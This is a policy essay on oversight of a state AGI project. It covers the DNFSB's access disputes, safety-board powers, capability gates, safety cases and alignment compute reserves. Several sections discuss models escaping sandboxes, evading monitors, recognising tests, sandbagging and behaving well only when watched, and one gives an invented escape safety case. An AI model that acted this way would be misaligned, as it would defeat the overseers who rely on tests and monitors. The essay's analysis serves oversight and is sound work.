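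Advice also depends on information, and the department has tried to restrict that too. In May 2018 it issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the DNFSB's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily. The department also claimed that it could decide what the board needed to see. In December 2019 Congress amended the law to replace "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of how hazardous the department considered a site, according to the notes on govinfo. Congress also confirmed that the board could see drafts and internal deliberations. The two agencies signed an agreement on how this access would work in February 2022, almost four years after the order.

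Congress responded firmly but took 19 months to change the law. An AGI project could complete several three-month training runs in that time.

The same 2019 act made it harder to keep the board's seats full. Members whose terms had ended could previously stay until a successor took office, but the act stopped this in most cases, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an audit for Congress. The DNFSB needs three members for a quorum. DNFSB's *Press Releases* show that it lost its quorum in October 2023, under President Biden, and regained it in September 2024, when Patricia Lee joined. That quorum lasted only about five months. The board's chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members, according to the inspector general's report, DNFSB OIG (2025).

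The term of Thomas Summers, the acting chair, ended on 18 October 2025. The Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, explained that he could have stayed longer to preserve a quorum, but the board already lacked one. Lee has been the only member since then. Her term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). In November 2026 the Arms Control Association reported that the White House had still not nominated enough members. By then the board had lacked a quorum for about 32 of the previous 37 months.

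Congress had anticipated short gaps, so the current statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lets the chair use the board's powers for a limited period without a quorum, in consultation with another eligible member. After a year without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations, according to The Spokesman-Review. It can still give advice, but the Secretary is not required to respond. Before he left, Summers delegated some authority to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department, so the board's engineers could continue their reviews.

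Those reviews soon became harder. The DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had not denied it any information in the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, the DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals and called its access problems the most significant in its history. The department had stopped inviting the board's staff to a regular call about safety across the weapons sites. It also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, saying the reviews were only for internal use.

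Another dispute at Pantex held up one of the DNFSB's safety reviews. The board's staff wanted to examine the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, because a stray current could be dangerous. In an April letter to the Energy Secretary, the DNFSB (2026) wrote that the department had paused its cooperation in March while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. By July, the board had still not been able to carry out the review.

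The department defended its position on legal grounds. In a memo of 10 March 2026, two senior officials told field managers that the DNFSB was "an advisory agency" with no power to direct operations, and that its staff had sometimes asked for more than the law allowed. The board's authority covers only defence nuclear facilities, and not the safety of the weapons themselves. The officials instructed department staff to withhold information and ask headquarters if they doubted that a request was within that authority. The DNFSB replied that the department had made similar claims in 2018 and that Congress had rejected them. It also quoted the statute, which entitles it to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work.

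Some officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering requests. The timing only partly fits that explanation, because the DNFSB reported no refusals in the first half of 2025, when it had already lost its quorum. Unanswered requests began to mount in October 2025, the month the board was reduced to one member. But the department was also trying to speed up production of plutonium cores for warheads at the time, so it might have pulled back from oversight even with a full board.

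The dispute was still unresolved on 23 November 2026, when Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the DNFSB lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada. The department had revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others in August under Project Velocity, an initiative it presents as a shift from procedural compliance to accountability for results. In a letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether the changes had weakened safety protections.

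Congress never gave the DNFSB the power to stop anything, so its record doesn't show that a board with binding powers would fail. But an AGI board could share two of its weaknesses. The president could neglect to fill the board's seats, and the project could use the limits on the board's jurisdiction to withhold information. Limiting the board to "technical safety," as Hastings-Woodhouse does, would make withholding information easier. A director could argue that tests of a model built for military planning were a strategic matter and keep the results from the board. A clause letting the board decide what it needs to see would help, but the DNFSB has such a clause and its staff still didn't get the documents.

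### Licences instead of advice

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids part of this problem because a company needs its licence to operate a commercial reactor, and cannot get one without submitting an emergency plan for a radiological accident. The Energy Department, by contrast, can refuse to send a document to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) and carry on working. An AGI project that needed its safety board's vote to start the next training run would be in much the same position as the company, and would have a reason to supply the evidence.

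Hastings-Woodhouse regards the NRC as the closest analogy for the powers she has in mind. Its five commissioners set binding rules, settle appeals, and delegate much of the other work to nearly 3,000 employees, who oversee 54 nuclear power plants. She thinks an AGI board could make the main decisions itself because it would supervise only one project. It would still need its own technical staff to check what the project's engineers told it. The DNFSB's staff have also kept some oversight going while most of the board's seats were empty.

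The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is an imperfect comparison because it mainly regulates companies outside the government. Congress gave much weaker powers to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's own nuclear weapons work.

A licence also protects people only as well as the standards behind it, and those can change. A September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) says that the NRC is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under a presidential order. One proposal would replace the rule that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. The new approach might be better, and the lawmakers say they support efficient regulation, but they question whether the NRC has examined the combined effect of so many changes. An AGI board could keep its power to refuse a training run but become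 much more permissive by raising the level of risk it accepts. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board set that level itself. She suggests requiring a supermajority for the most consequential decisions, and a change to the risk limit would be an obvious one to include.

### Choosing experts who disagree

When a president nominates members of the DNFSB, the National Academy of Sciences can offer a list of people qualified in nuclear safety. Such a list would be harder to draw up for AI, because people agree much less about what counts as expertise in its largest risks. Hastings-Woodhouse cites surveys in which published machine-learning researchers expected the danger to be smaller and to come later than people who work directly on AI safety did. Researchers at the companies building AGI expected it to arrive much sooner than academics did.

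A strong publication record is a poor test of whether someone could judge the risks. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, an informal poll at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, found that many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence". In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, and those who had were more worried.

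She would choose members for their knowledge of how AI could escape control or enable large-scale misuse. Some could come from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced models. Others could be specialists in testing military technology, who may know less about AI but have experience judging whether evidence shows that a complex system works.

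Given the survey result, a president who chose members for their knowledge of catastrophic risks would probably appoint a board more worried than the field as a whole, and opponents could call it biased. The board would lean this way whether learning about the risks makes people more worried or worried people are more likely to study them. A president who wanted approvals could instead appoint eminent researchers who consider the danger remote, and accurately describe them as respected experts in AI.

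The voting rule makes each appointment more important. If approval takes four votes out of five, two members who believe that no current safety case is good enough can keep the project stopped. A president who wants the project to proceed therefore needs four members willing to approve it. A limit of three members per party, like the DNFSB's, would do little to balance such a board, since people in the same party can disagree completely about the dangers of AI. Congress could reserve seats for different kinds of specialist, such as an alignment researcher and a weapons tester. The project would then at least have to explain its evidence to people who would look for different faults in it.

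## What would the project have to prove before it could scale up?

A board with a binding vote still needs rules about when the project must ask permission and what its engineers must show to get it. A capability gate sets these rules, and reporting that nobody has found a problem is not enough to pass it.

### Where the gates would stand

Developers train a large model in two main phases. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model learns to predict text and other data. In post-training, developers tune it for particular work and add safety features. Hastings-Woodhouse places checkpoints around these phases and around the model's later use, because she expects loss of control to become more likely as a model gains power and permissions. The evidence that engineers could offer changes considerably from one checkpoint to the next.

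| Checkpoint | What the project wants to do next | What the engineers could show |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Start the main computation | Plans, security measures and the behaviour of smaller models |
| After pre-training | Tune the model and add safety features | Tests of what the raw model can do |
| Before internal deployment | Let staff use the model, for instance to speed up research | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards |
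| Before each expansion of permissions | Give the model more systems, data or computing power | Logs of its behaviour under narrower permissions |

The board would have the least evidence before pre-training, when the model doesn't exist yet. Engineers could extrapolate from how earlier models improved, but such a forecast misses abilities that appear without warning. Later checkpoints would provide better evidence, but by then the project would have spent most of its money, and its leaders would want results to justify the spending.

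OpenAI has adopted a similar sequence for its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. As the model gets wider access, its alignment and the controls around it matter more. A state project's gates could reflect the same shift, so that a strong sandbox might justify more training but not a connection to the internet.

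Hastings-Woodhouse's list has no vote between her second and third checkpoints, even though a long reinforcement learning run in that period could make a model far more capable. In reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of post-training, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before developers continue any such run on a frontier model. A government project would do well to copy that rule.

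### Reports come before stops

Between checkpoints, Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to send reports to the board, a designated official in the executive branch, the auditors and the team that estimates risk. Reports would be due on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever effective compute grew by a set factor or a model showed a capability on a specified list.

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a training run that uses as much computation as before counts as twice as large. A project that counted only raw computation would miss that doubling.

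Each trigger can catch changes that the others miss. A quarterly report could reveal that staff had started using an old model for riskier work, even if no new training had taken place. The list of capabilities could catch a sudden jump in an ability a week after the quarterly report, provided that the ability was on the list and somebody was testing for it.

The level that triggers a report should be well below the level that stops work. Suppose the project must halt when a model can guide an amateur through making and releasing a biological weapon. It might require a report as soon as a model could correct a trained biologist's mistakes in one difficult step. The faster models improve, the larger the gap between the two levels has to be. If scores on a test can rise by 15 points between reports, a gap of 10 points is too small, because a model could cross it before anyone filed a report.

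Crossing the reporting level would not by itself stop the project. The board would also set a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm it would accept from the next step, and the engineers would have to show that the risk was lower. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. She suggests that an AGI board might accept less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of other harms.

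All this requires tests with pass marks, which most AI companies had not set when she wrote in 2025. Only xAI had said which tests it would use to track dangerous abilities, and it had not decided what scores would trigger a response. She found that OpenAI's sample tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks could only confirm that a model was in the company's lowest risk category. She wants the project to build "limit evals", which would test directly for abilities that could cause large-scale damage. These would be expensive, so the project could start with simpler tests and set its reporting levels very cautiously in the meantime.

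For urgent reports she would adapt CRITIC, a channel that US agencies have used since 1959 to send warnings to the president. Within a year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from about nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills to deliver a message in under ten minutes, and an AGI project could rehearse the discovery of a dangerous ability in the same way.

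### How far apart should the gates be?

The board must approve training at each new level of computing power, but Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how far apart those levels should be. As a guide to reporting, she cites the intervals at which companies' safety policies called for new tests: every twofold rise in effective compute at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. If the board used one of these intervals for approvals, the choice would greatly affect how often the project needed them.

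If effective compute rose a hundredfold, a project with a gate at every doubling would reach six gates, at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the starting level. With a gate at every fourfold increase, it would reach three, at 4, 16 and 64 times, and with a gate at every sixfold increase, two, at 6 and 36 times.

The time between gates depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it multiplies by g each year, growing by a factor of k takes 12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months. At fifteenfold growth a year, the hundredfold rise would take about 20 months without halts. The last column below adds a three-month halt at each gate.

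| Gate spacing | Reviews during a hundredfold rise | Months between gates | Months for the whole rise, with halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 | 3.1 | 38 |
| 4x | 3 | 6.1 | 29 |
| 6x | 2 | 7.9 | 26 |

If the project kept scaling during a three-month review at every doubling, the board would finish each review about two days before the next gate, and its findings would concern a model with half the effective compute of the current one. If work stopped for each review, scaling would take almost twice as long as without gates. Project leaders who feared a rival would press for wider spacing, shorter reviews or permission to keep training while the board deliberated.

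Fifteenfold annual growth is a fast but not absurd assumption. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a forecast that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Over seven years, that is about 3.7-fold growth a year in raw computation. To reach fifteenfold, better algorithms would have to quadruple the effectiveness of each unit of computation every year. If they only doubled it, the 2x gates would come about four months apart, and a three-month review would still take up most of the interval. Growth could be faster if AI systems sped up AI research.

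Real projects also scale in jumps. A 96-day training run on a fixed set of chips might use eight times as much computation as the last run, with the same algorithms. It would pass the old total on day 12, twice the total on day 24 and four times on day 48. A rule that required a vote at every doubling would stop this run twice before it finished. The board could instead approve the full eightfold rise before pre-training and rely on reports along the way, but it would be trusting a forecast across three doublings.

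Someone also has to measure effective compute, most likely the project's own engineers. They could delay a gate by underestimating how much their algorithms had improved, even if their records of chip use were accurate.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity instead, alongside other tests, to set capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. For a text of N words it equals exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave the word that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a one-in-ten chance every time would score 10. Perplexity would reflect better algorithms directly, so nobody would have to estimate their effect.

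Perplexity has limits as a measure of capability, some of which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and fail to capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code. A single national project could avoid the comparison problem by using one fixed set of texts. The failure to capture reasoning gains would be more serious, because reinforcement learning could make a model much more capable with little change in perplexity. A gate that depended on perplexity alone might therefore never stop the project from scaling up.

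### What goes into a safety case

Engineers build a safety case by starting from one overall claim, such as "this model will not escape from the research cluster". They divide it into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and explain why the evidence supports the claim. Many cases go wrong in this last step. For example, a hundred failed escape attempts support the claim only if the attackers were at least as skilled as the model.

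Safety cases came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four types. In an inability argument, developers show that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In a control argument, they show that safeguards would stop the model from causing one. In a trustworthiness argument, they accept that the model could do great harm but present evidence that it would not. The fourth type is deference to credible AI advisers, which developers might have to rely on if AI systems become much more powerful than people.

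These arguments would probably stop working for an AGI project in roughly that order. Inability is the easiest to test, since a model that cannot write working attack code poses little risk of a sophisticated cyberattack. But the project exists to build a model that can do nearly everything, so the inability arguments would fail if it succeeded. Control arguments might hold for longer. Deference is difficult because the board would need a safety case for the adviser.

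Research on safety cases has grown quickly. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Its researchers have since built on the work of Clymer and colleagues to produce a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities and a sketch of a case that relies on control measures. A template shows engineers which claims they need to support, but they still have to supply the evidence, and the template may make a poorly supported case look complete.

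Anthropic, which has published its own sketches of safety cases, writes that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, it would end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The company thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably out of reach.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a safety case that researchers wrote for a real deployment. They identified nine pathways by which a misaligned model could cause harm, and defended a few dozen small claims about the model's alignment and the monitoring around it. They then explained, in a couple of pages per pathway, why the evidence together implied a low risk. One advantage of this layout is that a board could assign different pathways to different experts. But the case doesn't cover any pathway the researchers missed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*,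 the newsletter writer thezvi raises a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which also work through a list of risks.

### A short case for one internal deployment

Suppose the project wants its researchers to use a new model to write and run experiments on an isolated cluster. They expect to give it one million tasks over three months. The overall claim is that the model will not escape the cluster unnoticed.

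An outside assessment of OpenAI provides a useful starting point. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four independent groups, including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers. Those claims are the first four rows of the table below, and the fifth row concerns the cluster itself. The evidence and figures in the table are invented.

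| Claim | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Reviewers checked the tasks and scoring rules for rewarded cheating | They missed a loophole |
| Strong tests do not draw out subversion | The model had a chance to escape in 30,000 test tasks and never tried | It recognised the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs from the previous model show no attempts | The new model has no record yet |
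| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt | They caught 490 of 500 attempts that staff planted | The planted attempts were cruder than a real one |
| The cluster would hold | Engineers estimate that one attempt in 100 would succeed | The model finds a route that they did not |

Even after the 30,000 clean tests, the engineers can be confident, at the usual 95 per cent level, only that the model tries to escape in no more than one task out of every 10,000. A model with that rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all the tests without an attempt, and over a million tasks it would make about 100 attempts.

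The monitors miss 2 per cent of attempts, and the cluster fails to contain 1 per cent. If these failures are independent, the expected number of unnoticed escapes is 100 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02, which means roughly a 2 per cent chance of one escape in three months. The nuclear limit of one meltdown in 10,000 years is equivalent to a chance of one in 40,000 over the same period, which is 800 times smaller. An escape differs from a meltdown, and the board might reasonably choose another tolerance, but this case would need far better evidence to meet a similar standard.

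The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A model skilled enough to find a hole in the cluster might also be able to hide its attempt from the monitors. If the monitors missed every attempt that broke through the cluster, the 100 attempts would produce one unnoticed escape on average, fifty times the earlier estimate, even with the same results on each separate test. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests of the monitors and the cluster together, against the same attacker.

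The claim about internal use is also hard to support because a new model has no track record before its first internal deployment. A small trial with a few users and harmless tasks could begin to build one. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules allow this because the board may approve a model for some purposes and not others.

OpenAI's experience supports starting small. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. This is a problem for a gate, because staff had access to the model before anyone knew which tests it needed. A trial can show which tests are missing, but it helps only if the failures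 it uncovers are small enough to survive.

### How good is the evidence?

The most serious weakness in the sample case is probably that the model could recognise when it is being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can learn to tell testing from real use. A model might then deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave well only when it expects to be watched. If the model in the example behaved well on half of its 30,000 tests because it recognised them, only the other 15,000 would provide evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The highest attempt rate the engineers could not rule out would double to one in 5,000.

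In practice they could not make even that correction with confidence, because they would not know which tests the model had recognised. The tests that matter most may also be the easiest to recognise. For example, if a routine coding task came with an unsecured internet connection, a person would suspect a test too.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines say developers should track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which the problem blocks the training run. This is better than only noting the problem alongside a good score. But developers often look for recognition in the reasoning that a model writes out, and a model could recognise a test without writing that down. The guidelines try to keep the reasoning honest by hiding it from the automated graders that score the model's work, so that training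 does not teach the model to write whatever earns a higher score.

That safeguard protects a source of evidence that may be shrinking. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so it proposes that the criteria for passing the first capability threshold focus on monitorability. A state project could likewise refuse to scale any model whose reasoning its monitors could no longer follow, even if it scored well on other tests.

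Long tasks cause a different problem because they are hard to test in large numbers. A tester can run thousands of ten-minute coding exercises in a day, but a specialist needs a long time to design and check one realistic project that would occupy a human expert for weeks. METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, has struggled to measure the newest models because its collection contains too few long tasks. An AGI project would want its models to work for weeks without supervision. It could not realistically run thirty thousand tests of that length, so the board would have to accept a much weaker statistical claim or rely on another kind of argument.

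Hastings-Woodhouse mentions that engineers might come to understand a model's inner workings well enough to show why it would not cause harm, or might prove its safety mathematically. Neither method is available for a whole frontier model, and Anthropic's doubts about guarantees apply to mathematical proof.

The September guidelines are best read as a plan for collecting evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, since each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express lists specific, practical measures: manual and automated reviews of training data, attacks on the sandboxes by partly trained versions of the model, and records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. Live monitors would alert a person on call and pause the run if necessary.

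The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a project that followed them would still need other rules for pre-training and internal use. thezvi thinks they would be a large improvement, but that even full compliance would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count any attempted misconduct as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. This addition is valuable for a board because a blocked escape shows that the sandbox held once, but also that the model tried to escape, which contradicts the claims about its training.

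### Who signs, and what happens if nobody can make the case?

Under the September guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* names the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Performance reviews for the managers in charge of the run would also take the quality of the case into account. This goes further than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which a safety advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders may reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

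Individual vetoes are stricter than the supermajority in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, since one refusal is enough to stop the run. But all three managers work for the organisation that wants the run to continue, and a director could replace any of them. thezvi would add the company's board and members of the technical staff. A state project could combine the two approaches by requiring its research and safety chiefs to sign a case before it went to the board, so that the board voted only on cases those chiefs were prepared to defend.

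Who bears the burden of proof matters as much as who has to sign off. Many company policies impose a restriction after someone finds a danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards are insufficient for the risks, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. If the tests miss the capability, the rule never applies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) instead proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build or use. Under that standard, a failed or missing test counts against the developer.

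Hastings-Woodhouse applies it strictly, so the project can't pass a checkpoint if the model is dangerous or if the science is too immature to tell. The engineers could still ask to train a smaller model or to limit the new one to a few harmless tasks. OpenAI similarly ran smaller experiments to gather evidence of alignment while it kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

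Software could enforce the rule day to day. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI called Control Room, which requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Each time a job needs output from the model, the system checks that the job is still authorised, and if Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request. However, the system cannot assess whether the approved safety case was sound. A hurried team may write its case to fit a decision that its leaders have already made. Investigators found this failing in the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft after one exploded in 2006.

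Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if tests are inconclusive, fear of a rival may tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe. She also thinks the project should stop advancing its models if it becomes clear that a mature science of testing will not arrive in time. The halt could last for years.

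## How much compute and money could be reserved for alignment research?

If a board stops the project because nobody can show that its model is safe, the project stays stopped until researchers learn how to show it, or until its leaders lose patience and restart it anyway. The researchers' speed depends partly on how many chips they have. Reserving a share of the project's chips for them sets that amount in advance, so they don't have to compete for it each week with colleagues who are building the next model.

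Without a reserve, alignment teams would probably lose out to capability teams when competing for compute. A capability team can show that a thousand more chips would finish a training run ten days sooner, while an alignment team can offer only an experiment that may well fail. A manager can defend choosing the training run every time, and after a year safety research will have received almost nothing, even though nobody decided to abandon it. If a reserve were required, this neglect would break a rule and someone could report it.

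### The proposed figures

The highest well-known figure is a third of AI research budgets. In October 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with more than 20 colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least that share on safety and ethical use. The journal *Science* published a revised version of their paper in May 2024. They argued mainly that safety was neglected, estimating that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned it, and they wanted funding comparable to what goes into making systems more capable. This is a reason to spend much more, but it doesn't establish that a third is enough. Their category is also wider than alignment, since it includes ethical use.

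OpenAI chose 20 per cent in July 2023 and published no calculation behind it either.

None of the five main designs for government projects sets an amount of compute or money for alignment research. Hastings-Woodhouse would organise the research by giving each line of work its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed. She also wants plans for using automated researchers on safety as well as on capabilities.

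*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), an early proposal, suggests spending "several billion dollars". At the time, the upper estimate of GPT-4's training cost was $200 million. Much of the money would go towards training models larger than any company would find profitable, in government data centres cut off from outside networks, so that researchers could study dangerous behaviour early. A reserve for alignment research would be hard to define in such a project, because the largest and riskiest training runs would themselves count as safety research.

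The industry's requests to government are mostly for more compute. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged congressional leaders in May to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips and data centres under government control, which he compared to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He wants it for running frontier models in national security work and does not ask Congress to reserve any for alignment. If Congress built such a supply and a later AGI project took it over, other users would already have claims on the compute before safety researchers could request any.

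### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI made its pledge when it set up its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one and run it on vast amounts of compute, so a shortage of chips would undermine the plan.

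OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, in different words. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which reads as a promise to the new team. Later, it spreads the 20 per cent "over the next four years", assigns it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and expects many teams to contribute. Neither version covers chips that OpenAI acquired after the announcement. OpenAI usefully distinguishes the new work from its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe, which would continue alongside it.

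The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said it never received close to 20 per cent. The team used the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers revised every quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between revisions. It still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the compute shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

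Five of the sources said the shortage was worst after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another thought the team had been short of compute from the start. A reserve is supposed to work without an influential advocate, but the sources told Kahn that Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for the team's chips.

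Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, they moved into the company's broader research arm. This could help them, since they may see new models sooner if they work beside the people building them. But it also dissolved the group with the best claim to the 20 per cent. By August, nearly half the staff working on AGI safety had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

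That summer, five senators wrote to OpenAI asking whether it would honour its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The senators left out that the commitment covered only compute the company had already secured. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to devote 20 per cent to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then posted that the share was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

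Within 13 months, the promise had broadened from superintelligence alignment to all safety efforts, which might include work that the original announcement had counted separately. OpenAI could argue that it hasn't broken the promise, because the four-year period that began in July 2023 doesn't end until July 2027.

### What a fixed amount becomes

Nobody told the team how to calculate its share. One of Kahn's sources listed three possible meanings of the pledge: 20 per cent each year for four years, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of it in the fourth. The table below applies each to a company that has 100 units of computing power when it makes the pledge and triples its total every year. This assumed growth rate is modest by the industry's recent standards.

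| Reading | At the pledge (total 100) | After one year (300) | After two years (900) | After three years (2,700) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 20 per cent of the current total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If each column represents a year's supply, the company has 4,000 units over the four years. The researchers would get 80 of them (2 per cent) under the most generous fixed reading, 20 (0.5 per cent) under the other two, and 800 if their share is of the current total. People interpreting the same sentence in good faith could therefore disagree by a factor of forty about how much the researchers should get.

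### A rule that is harder to dodge

A government project should reserve a share of all the compute it uses each month, including rented machines and contractors' machines used for the project. It should measure that share in computing power rather than number of chips. Suppose the project has 100,000 chips, of which 20,000 are old and the rest are five times as fast. If the director gives the old chips to the safety teams, those teams get a fifth of the chips but less than 5 per cent of the computing power.

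The reserved compute hours also have to be usable. Researchers can't train a large model on idle chips scattered across several buildings, or on a cluster they lose every morning. They need some large blocks of connected chips. They also need access to the project's newest model, because alignment research on a model two generations old may miss important failures.

A big training run makes the reserve harder to protect, because for three months the project will want every chip it has. The project would probably abandon an absolute ban on borrowing during the first such run. A better rule would let it borrow from the reserve up to a limit and record what it owes as a percentage of its total compute. If the project borrows 20 units when it has 100, it would owe 60 a year later when it has 300, and returning only 20 would make up a third of what it took. Unused hours could carry over in the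 same way, perhaps for six months, so that a team can save up for a large experiment but can't hoard capacity it will never use.

Deciding what counts as safety research is probably the hardest part. In August 2026 the figure of 20 per cent came up at OpenAI again, this time for the extra compute used by the company's new system for monitoring its models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this compute comes on top of the inference (the running of a trained model) that the system monitors, and that the amount varies with the workload. It is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to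 more capable AI agents.

Monitoring like this is valuable, but it is a running cost of using a dangerous model. Suppose a project with 100 units reserves 20 for alignment research, spends 50 on work that needs monitoring, and spends 10 on the monitoring itself. If an accountant charges those 10 units to the reserve, only 10 remain for research, even though no experiment has been formally cancelled. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* covers monitoring and alignment research under separate headings, and a project's accounts should separate them too.

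Even people acting in good faith can find it hard to decide what counts as alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, began largely as alignment research, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. A workable rule is to fund work from the ordinary budget if the project would have had to do it anyway to finish or operate its next model. This would exclude required safety tests and most work on product refusals from the alignment reserve. It would sometimes also exclude a good experiment that happened to help the product, but that seems an acceptable loss. The safety board's staff should apply the rule, since the director has an interest in defining alignment research broadly.

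Finally, auditors have to check how the compute was actually used. A data centre's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, logs who used how much and for how long. Auditors could compare these logs with electricity use to find machines missing from the records. They should also check waiting times, interrupted jobs and refused requests. At OpenAI, the refused requests alone would have revealed the shortfall in alignment compute within a quarter or two.

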